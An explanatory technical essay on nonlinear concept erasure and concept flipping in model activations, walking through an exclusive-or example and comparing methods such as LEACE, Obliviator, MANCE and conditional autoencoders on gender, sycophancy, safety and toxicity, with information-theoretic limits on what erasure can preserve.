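Suppose an activation has two coordinates, each 1 or −1, and all four combinations are equally common. The property is present if exactly one coordinate is positive, a pattern known as *exclusive-or*.

| Activation | Property | After LEACE or LEACE-Switch | First coordinate set to 0 | First coordinate reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | absent | (1, 1) | (0, 1) | (−1, 1) |
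| (1, −1) | present | (1, −1) | (0, −1) | (−1, −1) |
| (−1, 1) | present | (−1, 1) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
| (−1, −1) | absent | (−1, −1) | (0, −1) | (1, −1) |

The average is (0, 0) whether the property is present or absent, so the difference in means is zero and neither coordinate covaries with the label. LEACE therefore leaves the activations unchanged, and so does LEACE-Switch, which subtracts twice what LEACE does. Yet a probe that multiplies the two coordinates is always right, because the product is −1 when the property is present and 1 when it is absent.

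The last two columns show a perfect erasure and a perfect flip, and both are ordinary linear edits. The difficulty here is finding the direction. Reversing the second coordinate flips the property just as well, so which flip is better depends on what else the coordinates encode.

The averages are equal, but the two coordinates have a covariance of 1 when the property is absent and −1 when it is present, a difference that an eraser can use.

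### Protection against one kind of probe

One remedy is to add combined features, such as the product of the two coordinates, and then erase the property linearly from the longer list. *Kernelized Concept Erasure* (Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues, 2022) did this with kernels, which compare activations as if they had many such features. This prevented the targeted nonlinear probe from detecting the property, but other nonlinear probes still could.

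The exclusive-or example suggests why. If we delete the product from the list (x₁, x₂, x₁x₂), a probe can still recover it by multiplying the first two entries. In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) make the general point that such methods protect only against probes that are linear in the new features.

Their own method, Obliviator, trains a network to reduce a measure of dependence called the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion. Roughly, this measure is high if similar activations tend to have the same label. With suitable kernels, it is zero only if the activations and the label are statistically independent, in which case no probe of any kind can predict the label better than guessing. Between rounds of training, Obliviator makes useful information easier to read again so that the next round is less likely to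 destroy it. Less useful information was lost in more capable models, where the concepts were further apart in the activations.

### Staying close to natural activations

A nonlinear edit has more freedom than a projection, so it can more easily produce activations that the model never computes. Swaps between real sentences also have this problem. *MANCE* (Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar, 2026) assumes that natural activations lie close to a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the whole space. It predicts that an edit along this surface damages other information less than an equally effective edit that leaves the surface.

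MANCE repeats the following steps for 60 rounds:

1. Train a small neural network to predict the property from the current activations. Retrain it every eight rounds, since removing the easiest signal can expose another.
2. For each activation, find the nearest natural activations and compute the main directions in which these neighbours vary. These directions approximate the surface nearby.
3. Calculate the gradient of the probe's prediction, as the gradient-based flips in BERT did, but keep only the part that lies along those directions. Give more weight to directions in which the neighbours vary more, and rescale the result to a unit vector u.
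4. Change the activation to h′ = h − λ(u · h)u, with λ chosen so that it moves by at most a tenth of its average distance to the neighbours.

The last step has the same form as an erasure around zero with strength λ, but the average λ was about 29, and any value above 2 pushes a coordinate past its mirror image. The coordinate still moves only a short distance, because λ is large only when the coordinate is close to zero. Reversing u doesn't change the step, so it doesn't matter which value of the property the gradient points towards. No single step is therefore an erasure in the usual sense, and the evidence that 60 steps add up to an erasure comes from experiments.

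MANCE+ applies LEACE first, which makes the two groups' averages equal. MANCE++ also deletes the two directions in which the groups' covariance matrices differ most. In the exclusive-or example, this covariance step would erase the property by deleting the entire activation, although removing one coordinate would be enough. In real activations with 768 to 5,376 dimensions, deleting two directions is a small loss.

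Avitan and colleagues tested these methods in 119 settings. Of these, 39 paired 13 language models (0.5 to 27 billion parameters) with three properties: sycophancy, gender and safety. The other 80 used image activations from CLIP, a model that links images and text, and paired 40 facial attributes with two sets of control attributes each. After an edit, the researchers trained a new nonlinear probe to predict the erased property. They also measured how much accuracy other probes lost on control information, such as profession when the erased property was gender.

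The table gives the new probe's accuracy in percent, averaged over the 13 language models. MANCE++ lost at most five points on the control.

| Property | Always guessing the commonest value | LEACE | LEACE and the covariance step | MANCE++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 56.0 | 69.3 | 56.3 | 56.0 |
| Gender | 53.9 | 74.3 | 68.7 | 53.9 |
| Safety | 51.0 | 73.2 | 62.5 | 51.2 |

Sycophancy resembles the exclusive-or example in some models. In Mistral-7B, the probe still detected it with 92% accuracy after LEACE. Deleting two more directions reduced this to 55%, the level of guessing. Gender was still detectable after both linear steps, so some of the information about it must lie outside both the averages and the two main differences in covariance.

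When damage to the control was limited to one point, probes scored 1.6 points above guessing on average after MANCE++, compared with 4.3 after Obliviator, 14.1 after INLP and 18.3 after LEACE. However, MANCE++ met that limit in only 33 of the 39 language-model settings. With up to three points of damage, it reached the level of guessing on average in 37 settings. The comparison with Obliviator is uncertain because one table in the paper shows Obliviator meeting the one-point limit in all 39 settings, and another shows it doing so in 13.

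On images, the damage depended on which control attributes the edit had to preserve. When these were the five least correlated with the target, MANCE++ did at most one point of damage for 39 of 40 target attributes. When they were the five most correlated, it did so for only 19. For the target "male", the five most correlated attributes included wearing lipstick, with an absolute correlation of about 0.8.

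The probes may overstate how complete the erasure is. In Gemma-3-12B, the probe for gender did no better than guessing after LEACE, but its accuracy rose to 60.6% after the covariance step deleted two more directions. Deleting directions can't add information about gender, so the first probe must have missed some that was still there. Avitan and colleagues also report the best round for each setting, chosen by its results on the test examples. This favours methods with many rounds over LEACE, which has only one.

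The evidence that staying near the surface matters is weaker than it looks, because the version that followed the full gradient also dropped the cap on distance and used the average λ for every activation. In that version, leakage at the one-point limit was 5.7 points, and only 20 settings met the limit. Suppose the cap allows a distance of 0.5. A coordinate of 0.01 then gets a λ of 50 and a coordinate of 1 gets 0.5, for an average of about 25. Using 25 for both would move the second activation fifty times as far as the cap allows. Overly long steps could therefore explain much of the damage.

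Avitan and colleagues expect the same principle to help with other edits, such as steering, but they tested only erasure and only with probes. Nobody has yet shown what a language model writes after a MANCE edit.

### Dropping the label or changing it

The autoencoder with which Simai and colleagues erased and flipped gender can also handle properties that averages don't reveal. Ideally, its encoder e and decoder d satisfy

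d(e(h), c) = h

where c is the label. In the exclusive-or example, the code e(h) could be the second coordinate, x₂. If c is 1 for "absent" and −1 for "present", the decoder can then rebuild the activation as (c · x₂, x₂). Dropping the label leaves x₂, which reveals nothing about the property. Giving the decoder the opposite label turns (1, 1) into (−1, 1), which is the flip in the table.

The training loss, which measures dependence the same way Obliviator does, doesn't always determine the flip. A code that keeps the first coordinate instead would achieve the same loss but turn (1, 1) into (1, −1). To prove that the flip is exact, Simai and colleagues have to rule out such ties. When the remaining content takes discrete values, the proof works if no two values are equally common. In the example they are equally common, so the proof doesn't apply.

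For a test on generated text, the researchers trained the autoencoder on Qwen2.5-7B's activations for toxic and harmless prompts. They first replaced each activation with its "harmless" reconstruction, which ruined the text. Perplexity rose from 3.4 to 2,807. Encoding and decoding without changing the label did similar damage, so the cause was reconstruction error. They then added only the difference between two reconstructions:

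h′ = h + β[d(e(h), harmless) − d(e(h), toxic)]

Errors that both reconstructions share cancel out. β sets the strength of the edit. The method treats every activation the same way, so there is no need to check first whether an activation is toxic.

Simai and colleagues had the model continue 1,000 prompts by 20 tokens each. They rated the toxicity of the continuations with a classifier, computed their perplexity with the unedited model, and used the cosine similarity between the embeddings of prompt and continuation to check whether the text stayed on topic. Stronger edits reduce toxicity but also make the text worse, so the researchers compared methods at strengths that gave roughly the same similarity. Activation addition, an older method, adds a fixed vector.

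| Edit | Toxicity | Perplexity | Similarity to prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.163 | 3.44 | 0.387 |
| Activation addition, mild | 0.076 | 4.03 | 0.335 |
| MiMiC, mild | 0.078 | 3.94 | 0.351 |
| Autoencoder, mild | 0.074 | 3.81 | 0.352 |
| Activation addition, strong | 0.029 | 6.60 | 0.264 |
| MiMiC, strong | 0.018 | 7.66 | 0.266 |
| Autoencoder, strong | 0.018 | 6.86 | 0.263 |

The autoencoder gives a slightly better trade-off than MiMiC, mainly because its text is more fluent at the same toxicity. But adding a fixed vector more than halved toxicity, which should have failed if toxicity affected the output mostly through something like an exclusive-or pattern. The part of toxicity that affects the next word therefore seems to be largely linear.

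### Edits that later attention undoes

Simai and colleagues say they edited the last activation before the output layer because later attention to unedited positions partly undoes an edit made at an earlier block. They don't report how large this effect was.

Later layers can undo a flip by copying information from earlier words, which keep their original activations. Suppose a coordinate is positive for toxic text, and an edit at the current token moves it from 3 to −3. If two later layers each add 2 to the coordinate using information from the earlier words, it ends up at 1, which is toxic again. Hao and Linzen's results are consistent with this mechanism, since flipping grammatical number at the subject alone often failed when flipping it at every word succeeded.

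An edit after the last layer avoids the problem because no attention follows it. For the same reason, later tokens can't attend to the edited activation, so the edit has to be repeated for each new token. The edit also comes just before the model chooses a word, when it has already processed the prompt as toxic, so it changes only what the model writes next.

### When complete erasure costs other information

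Perfect erasure has to remove at least the property itself. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) gives the maximum that can remain:

I(Z; X) ≤ H(X | A)

Here X is the original activation, Z the erased one and A the property. The left side is the information that Z contains about X, and the right side is the uncertainty about X that remains once we know A. If Z contains no information about A, then knowing A makes none of Z's information about X redundant, so that information can be at most H(X | A).

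In the exclusive-or example, the activation contains two bits and the property accounts for one. Keeping only x₂ keeps the other bit, which is the most information an erasure can preserve. In general, an erasure reaches this maximum if the original activation is recoverable from the erased activation and the label, which is what the conditional autoencoder is trained to achieve.

This drawback matters when a useful feature is correlated with the property. Suppose a group is half women and half men, 90% of the women and 10% of the men are nurses, and everyone else is an engineer. If gender is erased perfectly, by any method, a probe must predict "nurse" equally often for women and men. The true shares of nurses differ by 80 percentage points, so the probe's error rates for the two groups must add up to at least 80%. The probe can therefore predict profession with at most 60% accuracy, even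 if the original activation revealed it perfectly.

*You Can't Have It Both Ways* (2026) derives a similar trade-off for removing concepts from image generators:

γ ≥ κ(1 − ε)/L

where ε measures how much of the concept survives, γ the damage to neighbouring concepts, κ how entangled they are, and L is a constant. If κ/L is 0.2, complete erasure causes damage of at least 0.2, while leaving half of the concept allows damage as low as 0.1. The results of thirteen existing methods were consistent with this boundary.

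*Does Representation Intervention Really Identify Desired Concepts and Elicit Alignment?* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) incorrectly states that, among all edits that make activations independent of a property, replacing every activation with the same average changes them least. If this were true, perfect nonlinear erasure would be impossible without a large loss of harmless information.

The exclusive-or example is a counterexample. Setting the first coordinate to zero makes the activation independent of the property and moves it by a squared distance of 1, whereas replacing every activation with the average, (0, 0), moves each by 2. The mistake in the proof is treating the edited activation as fixed once the label is known. Independence requires only that the edited activations have the same distribution for both labels, so they can still vary within each label, as x₂ does here.

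The extra disadvantage disappears if the content to be kept is independent of the property, as Simai and colleagues assume in their proofs. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025), which matches the distributions of the groups, makes the same assumption about part of the activation. The assumption fails for toxicity, as it did for gender in biographies, because the topic of a prompt alone predicted toxicity with 71.4% accuracy, where chance was 50%. Toxicity can therefore still be predicted at least that accurately after any edit that fully preserves topic.

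A small violation need not be serious. In a simulation, Simai and colleagues gradually increased the dependence between the property and one of three content coordinates. Probes stayed at chance on the property throughout. The two unrelated coordinates remained almost perfectly readable, while the third became less readable as the dependence grew.

Traces of a concept can remain even when erasure seems complete. Simai and colleagues erased dialect from BERT's activations for tweets and tested whether the resulting activations were independent of dialect. The test never detected dependence in samples of 1,000 tweets, but it did in 13 of 20 samples of 5,000. The type of probe also mattered. A neural network identified the dialect with 52.9% accuracy, close to guessing, while a method that looks up the most similar activations reached 57.3%.

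### Can a flip avoid the cost?

Reversing the first coordinate in the exclusive-or example is a reflection, so it preserves both bits of information. The upper limit on information applies only to edits that make the activation independent of the property, which this flip does not do. In the example with nurses, a flip could in principle turn every woman into a man with the same profession.

Moving every activation to the same value is different because the edit discards the original label and always gives the decoder "harmless". The result then depends only on the code, which is subject to the limit if it contains no information about toxicity.

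A gender experiment with Llama-2-7B shows the trade-off. Replacing the activation with its reconstruction under the opposite label made the model favour words of the target gender in 99.2% of cases. New probes could then recover the original gender with only 63.3% accuracy, down from 78.1%, but accuracy on profession also fell, from 56.2% to 49.5%. Adding a fixed vector instead left profession accuracy unchanged, but probes could then recover the original gender with 99.3% accuracy, presumably because the direction of the shift revealed it.

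Correlation can also make the flip less accurate. In the simulation, the average squared distance between the flipped activation and the true counterpart rose from 0.011 to 0.206 as the dependence increased, although a probe classified every flip as successful. The distance was about 1.5 when the activation was left unchanged. This flip goes through the erased code, so it can't restore content that the code has lost. A flip that keeps the original activation might do better, but if a property and some other feature always occur together, the flipped combination never occurs naturally, so the model has had no training on it.

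Flips can clearly avoid the limit when the property is independent of everything else, but none of these papers proves whether they can in general. For correlated properties, it is still unknown how accurate a flip can be without changing the features that normally accompany the property.
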